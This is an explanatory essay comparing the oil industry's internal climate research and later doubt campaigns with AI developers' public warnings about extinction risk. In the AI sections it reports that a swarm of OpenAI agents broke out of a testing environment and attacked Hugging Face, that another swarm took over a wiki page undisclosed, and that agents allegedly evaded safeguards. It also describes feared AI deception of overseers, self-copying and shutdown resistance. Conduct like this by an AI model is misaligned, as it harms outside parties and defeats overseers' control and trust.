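# Fossil fuel firms' internal climate research and AI developers' public risk warnings

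## What is being compared, and what is reversed?

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, oil companies and their American trade association learned that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and for decades afterwards the industry told the public that the science was in doubt. The leaders of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now say openly that their technology could kill everyone, and they keep building it. People who write about either industry have started to compare the two, often contrasting the oil companies' concealment of a danger with the AI companies' public warnings.

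The oil story became widely known in September 2015, when Inside Climate News began publishing *Exxon: The Road Not Taken*, a series of nine articles based on internal company documents going back to the late 1970s and interviews with former employees. *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings* (Breslow, 2015), published the same day as the first article, reported the central finding that Exxon's scientists had told executives as early as 1977 that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere and that fossil fuels were to blame. The company later spent nearly two decades raising doubts about climate science. "Exxon Knew" became a slogan, and dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies.

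In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Capital Brief, *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*). Many people seem to have noticed such warnings only in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. His note, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". It drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

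A week later, Robinson Meyer opened Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) by describing an unnamed corporation. Its products drive the economy, a Republican president wants Americans to have as much of them as they like, and one of its researchers tries to tell the executives that those products threaten humanity. The description fits both Anthropic and Exxon around 1980, and Meyer turned to Exxon next.

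### The companies

Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged to form ExxonMobil in 1999, so a Mobil advertisement from before then is evidence about Mobil but only weak evidence about Exxon. The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the main trade association of the US oil and gas industry. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) trace the API's awareness of possible warming to the 1950s at the latest. They chose to study ExxonMobil partly because its papers contain the largest public collection of warming forecasts from any single company. Much of the detailed evidence about "the oil industry" is therefore about ExxonMobil alone.

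An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and which Fortune (2026) calls SpaceXAI. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction, and Musk has warned of it for more than a decade, as Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out.

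Meta is the exception. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, reports in *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) that Meta's leaders rarely address them. It named Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest opponents of the extinction argument at any major company. Google's leaders differ in their public messages. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

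### What each industry's product might do

Sunlight warms the land and the sea, which give off that heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs part of the outgoing infrared and sends some of it back down. The surface then has to grow warmer before as much energy leaves the planet as arrives. Coal, oil and gas hold carbon that lay underground for millions of years, and burning them turns it into carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries. Supran and colleagues calculate the extra heating with a standard formula:

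$$\Delta F = 5.35 \ln\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, $C$ is the later concentration, and $\Delta F$ is the added heating in watts per square metre. Doubling the concentration adds 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre, and a second doubling adds the same amount. The oceans take up much of the heat at first, so the temperature lags behind the rise in carbon dioxide. Human activity accounts for almost all the warming since the late nineteenth century.

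Loss of control over an AI system has no such formula. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell from those numbers how the model will behave in a situation nobody tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls modern AI "grown more than designed" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). An unwanted tendency that produces a bad answer in a chatbot can produce unwanted actions in an AI agent, which is a model that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

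*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote for the state's governor, treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction in which a model operates in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer. This happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

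People inside the companies fear a loss of control that nobody could undo. A capable enough system might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other machines and resist a shutdown. The fear is greater if AI systems take over the design of their successors, because their abilities could then grow faster than anyone's means of checking them. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) without more robust alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions. He wrote that most people could then die.

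Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but never regain control. Public estimates often don't distinguish between the two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

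Such figures are personal judgements, and there is no equivalent of the temperature record to test them against. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* listed loss of control among the risks with growing but unclear evidence. At the time, some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

### Four things to compare

Comparisons with oil companies have not always led to the same conclusion. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) predicted that people in the AI industry would behave as oil companies had, because they too had a financial interest in dismissing the danger.

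By March 2023 developers were discussing the danger themselves, which changed the comparison. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical ExxonMobil climate statement that is excellent and full of promises about what the company will do once warming becomes a real threat, but includes no plan to pump less oil before then. Alexander read OpenAI's new safety statement in much the same way, though he found the promise more believable from OpenAI. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives broke with corporate tradition by talking up catastrophe. Most twentieth-century industries responded to bad news about a product by calling for more research, and even nuclear companies played down the chance of catastrophe.

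These writers looked at different parts of corporate behaviour. A fair comparison has to cover, for each industry, what firms believed in private, said in public, did with their products and asked of governments.

| | Oil companies | AI developers | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief | Exxon's scientists expected harmful warming and told executives | Staff describe real fear of catastrophe; outsiders see little of the internal evidence | Open |
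| Public statements | The science is uncertain | AI could cause extinction (Meta's leaders dissent) | Yes, on the face of it |
| Product | Kept producing oil and gas | Keep training and releasing stronger models, with some pauses | Open |
| Requests to governments | No binding limits on emissions | Common rules, though critics point to lobbying against some of them | Open |

Even the contrast in public statements has limits. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, argued in court in early 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the platforms for addiction. A corporate group can dispute current harm from one product while some of its executives warn about future harm from another.

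Historians have dated memos as evidence of what Exxon privately believed, but the evidence of what AI developers privately believe is mostly the word of employees. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior staff tend to be more concerned, and Coxon wrote that executives soften their language for the press and admit more fear in private. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If Coxon is right, the public warnings understate what the speakers believe, and AI developers also have a gap between private and public speech, though a far narrower one than Exxon's.

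The two industries seem at first to behave alike. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI announced that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI has kept building, although it had paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face.

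Inside Climate News found that Exxon lobbied to block federal and international action on greenhouse gases. Pachocki, by contrast, wants the safety frameworks that AI companies now adopt voluntarily to become mandatory, with outside auditors and public agencies to enforce them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, is unconvinced. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lawmakers may hear much more of a company's lobbying than of its chief scientist's essay.

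### Knowing, concealing and causing delay

People who say "Exxon Knew" usually mean that the company knew about warming, that it concealed what it knew, and that the concealment delayed action on the climate. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true of a company even if another is false.

Saying that a company knew something means that particular employees had good grounds for believing it and that people with the power to act heard about it. Exxon's papers meet that test fairly directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Exxon's own research confirmed fossil fuels' role in global warming* describes a company scientist, James Black, telling an audience of powerful oilmen at headquarters that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet and could eventually endanger humanity. The dates are less settled for other firms. Supran and colleagues placed Ford's awareness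 in the 1970s and Shell's in the 1980s, but Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee gives 1961 for Ford and 1975 for Shell. Such dates come from the oldest documents found and could change if older ones turn up.

It is harder to say what can be known about AI's risks. Nobody can yet know that AI will cause extinction, and Hubinger's figure is a belief about how likely that is. But developers can know what their models did in tests, how often monitoring failed, and whether they have a plan for controlling a superintelligence, which Hubinger says Anthropic lacks.

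Concealment can mean silence, a withheld document or a public statement that contradicts a private one. ExxonMobil rejects the charge of concealment. In *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023), its spokesman said that the company's climate research had produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed, and that critics had recast internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. The record partly supports the company on secrecy, since five of the 12 documents in which Supran and colleagues found warming projections were peer-reviewed papers, the earliest from 1985. The other seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985.

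However, publishing research in a journal does not answer a charge of contradiction. Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who worked with Exxon-funded researchers in the 1980s, was not surprised by how much Exxon knew. He said the problem was that the company was paying people to put out misinformation at the same time.

An AI developer can warn publicly about the largest danger while saying little about a particular event. Kahn reported evidence that a separate swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) alleged in a letter to OpenAI that the company's agents had evaded safeguards on a larger scale than it had admitted.

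Delay is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Natalie Mahowald, a climate scientist at Cornell University, asked how many thousands of lives were lost because of Exxon's campaign. Answering that requires estimating what governments and consumers would have done if the company had spoken plainly, and cheap fuel and reluctant voters would have slowed them anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* addresses this problem by looking for specific moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Its academics also state that they do not assume AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco firms.

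For AI developers, the matching accusation may be that they move too fast, which they could do while being entirely candid about the risks. As Alexander explains, every half degree of warming does more damage, whereas an AI model might do little harm until it reaches some threshold of ability, which seems to leave developers free to build up to that point. Critics reply that each advance brings the threshold closer and leaves safety researchers less time. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 within about a year, a shift he thought somewhat too large.

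Candour about risk might even slow regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction drew European politicians' attention away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and helped the industry weaken the European Union's AI Act. As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and some months later pushed to water down much of the act. The order of these events does not show that one caused the other.

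## What did the oil companies know about warming?

The oil industry first heard about global warming from outside scientists in the 1950s. By the early 1980s Exxon had its own climate models, and their forecasts proved about as accurate as anyone else's. Several of the people who collected and interpreted the industry's papers also campaign against oil companies or help to sue them, so it matters who is describing each document.

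### Warnings from outside

Franta's *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured* begins its account in 1954, when scientists at the California Institute of Technology privately told the API that fossil fuels were probably causing carbon dioxide to build up in the air. Franta is a historian who openly opposes the industry, but readers can check the archived documents the chapter relies on.

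In 1957 researchers at Humble Oil, which later became part of Exxon, published their own measurements of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Fossil fuels have lost their carbon-14 over millions of years underground, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air and the sea. The researchers looked for that dilution.

*Climate Fraud 101* (Carpenter and Allen, 2026) also dates the industry's knowledge to 1957. Written for the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that wants oil companies to pay for climate damage, it concludes that major companies had learned by then that fossil fuels "would fundamentally alter the Earth's climate". The Humble team could not have established that much, because it had traced where fossil carbon was going, not how much warming it would cause.

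Two years later the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, spoke to oil executives in New York. He told them that a 10% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide would melt the ice cap and submerge the city. The concentration has risen by about a third since then. Ice has melted and sea levels have risen, but far less than Teller predicted.

In 1965 White House advisers described the danger of warming in a public report. The head of the American Petroleum Institute relayed the warning to the industry and predicted that the country would probably need a non-polluting way to power its cars, buses and trucks.

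The API then paid the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation in California, to review what scientists knew about gases that pollute the air. Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins delivered their report in 1968. They thought significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000, a warning that Supran later cited to the Senate Budget Committee. They also thought that existing research explained the build-up of carbon dioxide well enough, but that work on controlling emissions was missing.

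Not everyone was sure that the planet would warm. In 1969 an official from the US Department of Commerce told a meeting of mining and petroleum engineers that carbon dioxide might heat the Earth or that particles blocking the sun might cool it. An oil executive who had followed all of this would have known by 1970 that warming was a serious possibility, but the documents do not show how many executives had done so.

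### Exxon's own research

According to Franta, James Black told Exxon's Management Committee in July 1977 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm most of the Earth by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much.

Black also showed them two scenarios. If fossil fuel production kept growing until about 2060, carbon dioxide would reach five times its pre-industrial level. If production began to fall in 2025, the concentration would still roughly double.

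Black was summarising other people's research. One of the graphs came from a paper that the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. had published four months earlier. It showed carbon dioxide pushing the Earth into a "super-interglacial", hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Black sided with the majority of scientists in expecting warming. Supran and colleagues note that scientists who expected cooling wrote only about 14% of the peer-reviewed literature between 1965 and 1977.

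Exxon soon began its own research. In a 1978 memo, company scientist Henry Shaw argued that Exxon needed a credible team that could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

The most ambitious experiment ran from 1979 to 1982 aboard a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*. Exxon's scientists, working with oceanographers from Columbia University, wanted to know how much carbon dioxide the oceans would absorb. The more the oceans absorbed, the longer the world could burn fossil fuels before the gas reached any given concentration in the air. Instruments measured carbon dioxide in the air and surface water as the ship travelled between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. The sea absorbs the gas where its pressure is higher in the air than in the water.

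In October 1979 Steve Knisely, who worked in an Exxon planning division, calculated what it would take to stop carbon dioxide from building up in the atmosphere. He estimated that only about 20% of the recoverable fossil fuel could be burned before the concentration doubled. To stay below 440 parts per million, which he assumed was relatively safe, the world would have to get half its energy from non-fossil sources by 2010, and emissions would have to peak in the mid-1990s.

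Knisely expected the carbon dioxide concentration to reach 400 parts per million around 2010 if fossil fuel use was not limited. It reached that level in 2013. Franta calls the predictions remarkably accurate, which is fair for the concentration. But Knisely also said that melting ice caps might trigger earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, so a manager reading the study in 1979 had some reason to treat parts of it as speculation.

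Exxon's engineers also looked at capturing carbon dioxide from flue gases. In an internal 1981 study, they called the cost of doing this on a large scale "exorbitant". They thought only saving energy and shifting to renewable sources might make sense.

Other companies were hearing similar forecasts. From 1979 to 1983, the API and some of the largest American oil companies ran a task force to follow and share climate research. The minutes of a February 1980 meeting record a presentation by John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University. He expected warming of 1°C by 2005, which people would barely notice, 2.5°C by 2038, which would have major economic consequences, and 5°C by 2067, which would be catastrophic around the world. Those dates now look somewhat early.

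Laurmann had argued in the journal *Science* the year before that the world needed to act immediately, because replacing one energy source with another takes decades. If that was right, a company could not wait for visible damage before acting.

### Cohen's letter and the 1982 primer

In August 1982 Exxon's climate modellers met colleagues from other departments, including public affairs, to discuss what to do with their results. On 2 September Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical science laboratory at Exxon Research and Engineering, wrote a letter about the meeting.

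Cohen described a "clear scientific consensus" that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the average temperature by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Exxon's own modelling was consistent with this. Cohen recognised that the work might attract the press because of the company's main business, and that journalists might exaggerate it, but he thought Exxon had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish. To do otherwise, he wrote, would be "a breach of Exxon's public position and ethical credo on honesty and integrity".

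People often cite this letter as proof that Exxon knew about warming, and it is very good evidence of that. It is also evidence that Exxon did not hide its research at the time. Cohen wanted the results published, and Exxon's scientists later published them.

Two months later M. B. Glaser, an Exxon manager, circulated a primer on the greenhouse effect widely among the company's managers. It included a graph of future carbon dioxide and temperature that, as far as Supran and colleagues could tell, Exxon's scientists had produced without outside help. On that graph, 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would make the world 1.3°C warmer than 450 would. Exxon marked the primer as proprietary. In his covering letter, Glaser allowed employees to draw on it when they talked to outsiders, but not to give them copies.

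By then Exxon was scaling back the research. ClimateFiles, an archive run by a research group critical of the industry, lists a 1982 memo about cutting the carbon dioxide programme. Exxon's scientists kept working on climate models, which cost much less than fitting out a tanker.

### Thinner ice in the Beaufort Sea

Exxon also applied climate forecasts to its own operations. Between 1986 and 1992 Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Imperial Oil, Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, led a team that studied how a warmer Arctic would affect drilling. The team sent its findings to Exxon's offices in Houston and New Jersey. Croasdale told an engineering conference in 1991 that any major project with a life of 30 or 40 years would need to take possible warming into account.

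A 1992 paper on petroleum operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada, came to light in 2026 among documents that the Massachusetts attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against ExxonMobil. Kusnetz (2026) reported on the filings that October in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*. The paper forecast a "much thinner ice sheet" and concluded that offshore drilling would become easier and cheaper if the ice eased as predicted.

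Those details come from *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, an opinion piece that Regunberg (2026) wrote with David Arkush in support of the lawsuits. It presents the paper as a sample of what oil companies are still hiding. But the Los Angeles Times (2015) had already reported that Croasdale shared the main conclusion in 1992, telling an audience of academics and government researchers that warming "can only help lower exploration and development costs" in the Beaufort Sea. Croasdale also warned them about hazards such as higher sea levels.

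The paper is more useful as evidence of how seriously Exxon took the forecasts. Exxon's engineers thought warming was likely enough to justify estimating its cost. They were not necessarily certain, since a careful company also plans for things that may never happen.

### Shell, Total, coal and cars

Exxon's European competitors had reached similar conclusions. In 1971 the magazine of the French company Total ran an article that predicted 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide by about 2010 and called the expected warming "quite worrying". The writer thought melting polar ice and rising seas could be catastrophic.

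Shell's planners wrote two confidential scenarios in 1989. In one, emissions peaked around 2000 and carbon dioxide levelled off at 400 parts per million. In the other, emissions kept rising, storms and droughts grew worse, and refugees crossed borders in such numbers that "civilization could prove a fragile thing". Planners write scenarios to help managers think about what might happen, so the second scenario is weaker evidence of what Shell expected than a forecast would be.

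Supran and colleagues trace awareness of global warming to the 1960s in the coal industry, and to the 1970s at General Motors and the electric utilities. However, being aware of a problem requires much less knowledge than forecasting it.

### How good were the forecasts?

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes analyzed the numbers in Exxon's climate research, rather than the scientists' words, which journalists and historians had mostly studied. The three researchers searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014 for temperature forecasts that included the carbon dioxide levels used to make them. They found such forecasts in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers.

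Those 12 documents contained 16 projections, because some documents covered high, middle and low emissions. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and reproduced the other four from outside research.

The researchers digitised the graphs and compared each projection with observed temperatures, from the year of the document until 2019 or the end of the projection. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists between 1970 and 2007 averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C.

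A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval of its difference from the observed warming included zero, meaning that uncertainty could explain the difference. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. But several projections on one graph usually come from a single model, so counting them separately gives that model extra weight. When the researchers counted each graph or table as one dataset, 10 of 12 (83%) passed.

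This is the source of the widely quoted finding that 63 to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate. The range comes from counting the same results in two ways, and does not mean that the forecast temperatures were 63 to 83% correct.

A vague forecast can pass this test more easily than a precise one. The two datasets that failed were among only three that Exxon's scientists had reported without a range of uncertainty. Supran and colleagues therefore used a skill score as well, which measures how much better a forecast did than a forecast of no change:

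$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no change}}}$$

Each $E$ is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between the forecast and observed temperatures at each point. A perfect forecast scores 100%. A score below zero means that assuming no warming would have been more accurate.

The sum is simple if both the forecast and the real temperature rise in a straight line from the same starting point, because the errors are then proportional to the differences in slope. As an illustration, suppose a scientist forecast 0.20°C of warming per decade and the world warmed by 0.18°C:

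$$S = 1 - \frac{|0.20 - 0.18|}{|0 - 0.18|} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.18} \approx 89\%$$

The test is fairly lenient. A forecast of 0.36°C, twice the real figure, would score zero, and any smaller forecast of warming would get a positive score.

The 16 projections scored 67% on average, and the 12 from the company's own models scored 72%. The oldest, which Black showed to management in 1977 as part of Exxon's most famous early warning, scored lowest, at minus 22%, because it predicted far too much warming. However, his estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was reasonable.

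### Why actual emissions matter

A forecast of future temperature depends on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and on how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Climate scientists can study the response, but they can't be expected to foresee economic growth or government policy. Wrong assumptions about emissions can therefore make a good model's forecast inaccurate, or happen to cancel out a poor model's errors.

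Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, dealt with this by comparing the warming in each model with the added heating that caused it. Supran and colleagues borrowed the method:

$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature and $\Delta F$ is the added heating from human activity, in watts per square metre. Multiplying $\Delta T/\Delta F$ by 3.7, the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the warming expected by the time the concentration has doubled.

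Suppose a model predicted 0.25°C of warming in a decade from 0.50 watts per square metre of extra heating. The world warmed by only 0.18°C, but emissions grew more slowly than assumed and added only 0.36 watts. Although the temperature forecast was nearly 40% too high, the model's physics was right, because the forecast and the observations both imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2.

In a 1985 paper, the Exxon scientist Brian Flannery and an academic, Martin Hoffert, ran one model with three levels of emissions. The middle level was close to actual emissions, and its projection scored 99%, the best result of all 16 projections. The projection for the high level scored only 28%, but this rose to 92% once the comparison allowed for actual emissions.

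| Projections | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after allowing for actual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 reported by ExxonMobil scientists | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from the company's own models | 72% | 75% |
| Black's 1977 projection | −22% | −49% |
| Hoffert and Flannery 1985, high emissions | 28% | 92% |
| Hoffert and Flannery 1985, middle emissions | 99% | 89% |
| Hoffert and Flannery 1985, low emissions | 64% | 77% |
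| Academic and government models, 1970–2007 | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three scenarios, 1988 | 38 to 66% | 28 to 81% |

With this adjustment, 12 of the 16 projections and 9 of the 12 datasets were consistent with what happened, which is 75% either way.

Black's projection did even worse after the adjustment, so wrong emissions assumptions cannot explain its failure. A likely reason is that many models of the 1970s ignored the time it takes to heat the oceans, which Hausfather and colleagues found made them respond too strongly. Several of these models still forecast temperatures well because they also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

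James Hansen, a NASA scientist, presented his projections to the US Congress in 1988. Exxon's average score is higher than any of Hansen's on temperature alone, but this doesn't show that Exxon had better scientists. Hansen meant scenario A to be on the high side of reality and scenario C to be an extreme case of low emissions, and he thought scenario B was perhaps the most plausible. Exxon's average also includes four projections from its own models dated 1994 or later, when scientists had more evidence.

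Even the adjusted scores are not a fair test of scenario C. There, the added heating stays roughly constant after 2000, but the oceans keep warming from earlier emissions. Dividing the warming by the added heating therefore makes the model look too sensitive. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, also cautions that the correction works poorly for this scenario.

The evidence from Exxon is thinner than 16 projections might suggest, because seven of them came from a single model in 1985 and another four came from one later model. Supran and Oreskes also have a stake in the subject, since they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil company shares. They disclose this in the paper. Their method follows Hausfather's, and anyone can repeat the calculations from the public documents.

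The researchers found other successful predictions. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. The middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human influence on the climate.

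In five studies between 1982 and 2005, company scientists also estimated how much more carbon the world could release while keeping warming to about 2°C. For the years 2015 to 2100, their answers ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes. A more recent estimate is 442 to 651 billion tonnes.

### Was it secret?

Much of the science was public. The most accurate forecast, by Hoffert and Flannery, appeared in a volume published by the US Department of Energy. Academics helped develop the models behind 11 of the company's 12 in-house projections. Imperial Oil published a discussion paper on global warming in March 1990 and another about a year later. The Climate Investigations Center's *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com* notes that the 1990 paper stressed the remaining uncertainties.

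ExxonMobil therefore has a point when it answers the charge of secrecy by listing its published papers. Its spokesman Alan Jeffers made a related argument in 2016, saying it was not credible that the company had "definitive knowledge" of human-caused climate change before the world's scientists did (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*).

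The results of Supran and colleagues support Jeffers's point that Exxon's understanding moved with the field. They found that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists, but not that it knew more. Black relied on published research in 1977, and in 1982 Cohen reported that Exxon's results matched the consensus.

Outsiders could not see how employees applied the science to the business. Knisely's study of how much fuel would have to stay in the ground and Glaser's primer were both proprietary. Exxon circulated its conclusions about carbon capture internally, and Shell kept its scenarios confidential. An investor could have found Flannery's forecast in a library without learning that Exxon's staff had connected such forecasts to the future of its main product. Supran and colleagues found no sign that ExxonMobil had told investors or the public about the emissions limit its scientists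 had calculated.

It is less clear that the companies knew what to do about warming. Franta argues that by 1980 scientists inside and outside the industry understood that the world had to start replacing fossil fuels at once. But in the US National Academy of Sciences' 1983 report on the problem, the economist Thomas Schelling rejected the idea that the solution had to involve fossil fuels just because they caused the problem. Another economist, William Nordhaus, thought that adapting to a warmer climate might well be cheaper than taxing fuel. Franta objects that neither offered evidence for this. Still, an oil executive in 1983 could have pointed to respected economists who saw no need to hurry.

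None of the ExxonMobil scientists whose documents Supran and colleagues examined suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. Their forecasts had an average uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for independent researchers, and neither range included zero warming.

If ExxonMobil's understanding kept pace with the field, as Jeffers's defence implies, the company should have become more confident during the 1990s that humans were warming the climate, as the IPCC did. Yet its chief executives were still publicly questioning the human role years later.

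## What did the oil industry tell the public, and what did it achieve?

In 1997 Lee Raymond, then Exxon's chief executive, gave a speech to the World Petroleum Congress. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the company, summarises him as saying that global warming was not happening, and that oil and gas would have nothing to do with it even if it were. The IPCC had announced in 1995 that it could detect a human influence on the climate.

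By 1997 fossil fuel companies had been running a doubt campaign for almost a decade, using organised public communication to make settled science look uncertain. Such a campaign can delay action without convincing anyone that the planet isn't warming, because people who think scientists are still arguing about a problem have a good reason to put off paying for a solution. Companies that sell fuel benefit from the delay.

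By 1988, the year Hansen testified to Congress and governments created the IPCC, Exxon had decided to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, according to Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. A 1989 memo described in the testimony recommended stressing the cost of cutting emissions. Much about the climate was uncertain in 1988, but the message became misleading because companies kept repeating it as the evidence grew stronger.

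### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of companies and trade associations, ran the largest of the early campaigns. Brulle (2022) reconstructed its history in *Advocating inaction* from tax records, congressional testimony, interviews and 842 press mentions. The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group, set up the coalition in June 1989, and its membership grew from 16 to 79 in two years.

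Oil and gas firms made up only about 15% of the membership on average, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45%. But the API was a member from the beginning and represented all the major oil companies.

The coalition told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to make cuts too. A politician who accepted the science could still object to the cost, or to paying it when China would not.

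The day before the IPCC presented its 1992 assessment, the coalition held a press conference with two well-known critics of climate science, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer. They argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". In a video it handed out at the Rio Earth Summit that year, the coalition promised that more carbon dioxide would increase harvests and help feed the hungry.

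In 1993 the coalition hired the firm of E. Bruce Harrison, a public relations expert who had developed the attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. Harrison's firm placed opinion articles, briefed reporters and looked for outside experts to support the coalition's claims. It also planned to recruit business leaders in particular congressional districts to make the coalition's case locally.

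Brulle found that the coalition paid some of these supposedly independent voices. Newspaper readers would often have had no way of knowing this. It is less clear whether the coalition paid the scientists who disputed warming, although Singer applied for money to do such work.

In 1995 the Global Climate Coalition's own advisers, including a Mobil employee, wrote an internal primer on climate science that rejected contrarian scientists' arguments as unconvincing. The coalition kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory emissions cuts. This is some of the best evidence of deception outside Exxon, because the same organisation produced both the private assessment and the public message at about the same time.

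After the IPCC's 1995 finding, the coalition joined critics in accusing Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter on human influence, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chair defended Santer, and government delegates largely dismissed the charges. An IPCC official later called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in October 1996.

### The 1998 plan

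In December 1997 negotiators in Kyoto agreed that developed countries would cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. The Kyoto Protocol set no such targets for developing countries. Four months later, 13 people drafted the API's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998). They included employees of the API, Exxon, Chevron and the electric utility Southern Company, as well as several members of conservative and libertarian groups.

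The "Global Climate Science Communications Plan" said victory would come when ordinary citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science, that recognition became "conventional wisdom", and supporters of the Kyoto treaty appeared "out of touch with reality". It included surveys of public opinion before and during the campaign.

To get there, they wanted to:

- recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate, and send them to brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets
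- supply newspapers with a steady stream of opinion columns and letters written by scientists
- set up a non-profit "Global Climate Science Data Center", with staff on loan from companies and a budget of $5 million over at least two years
- give schools teaching materials about the uncertainties, which the authors hoped would "erect a barrier" against future treaties like Kyoto.

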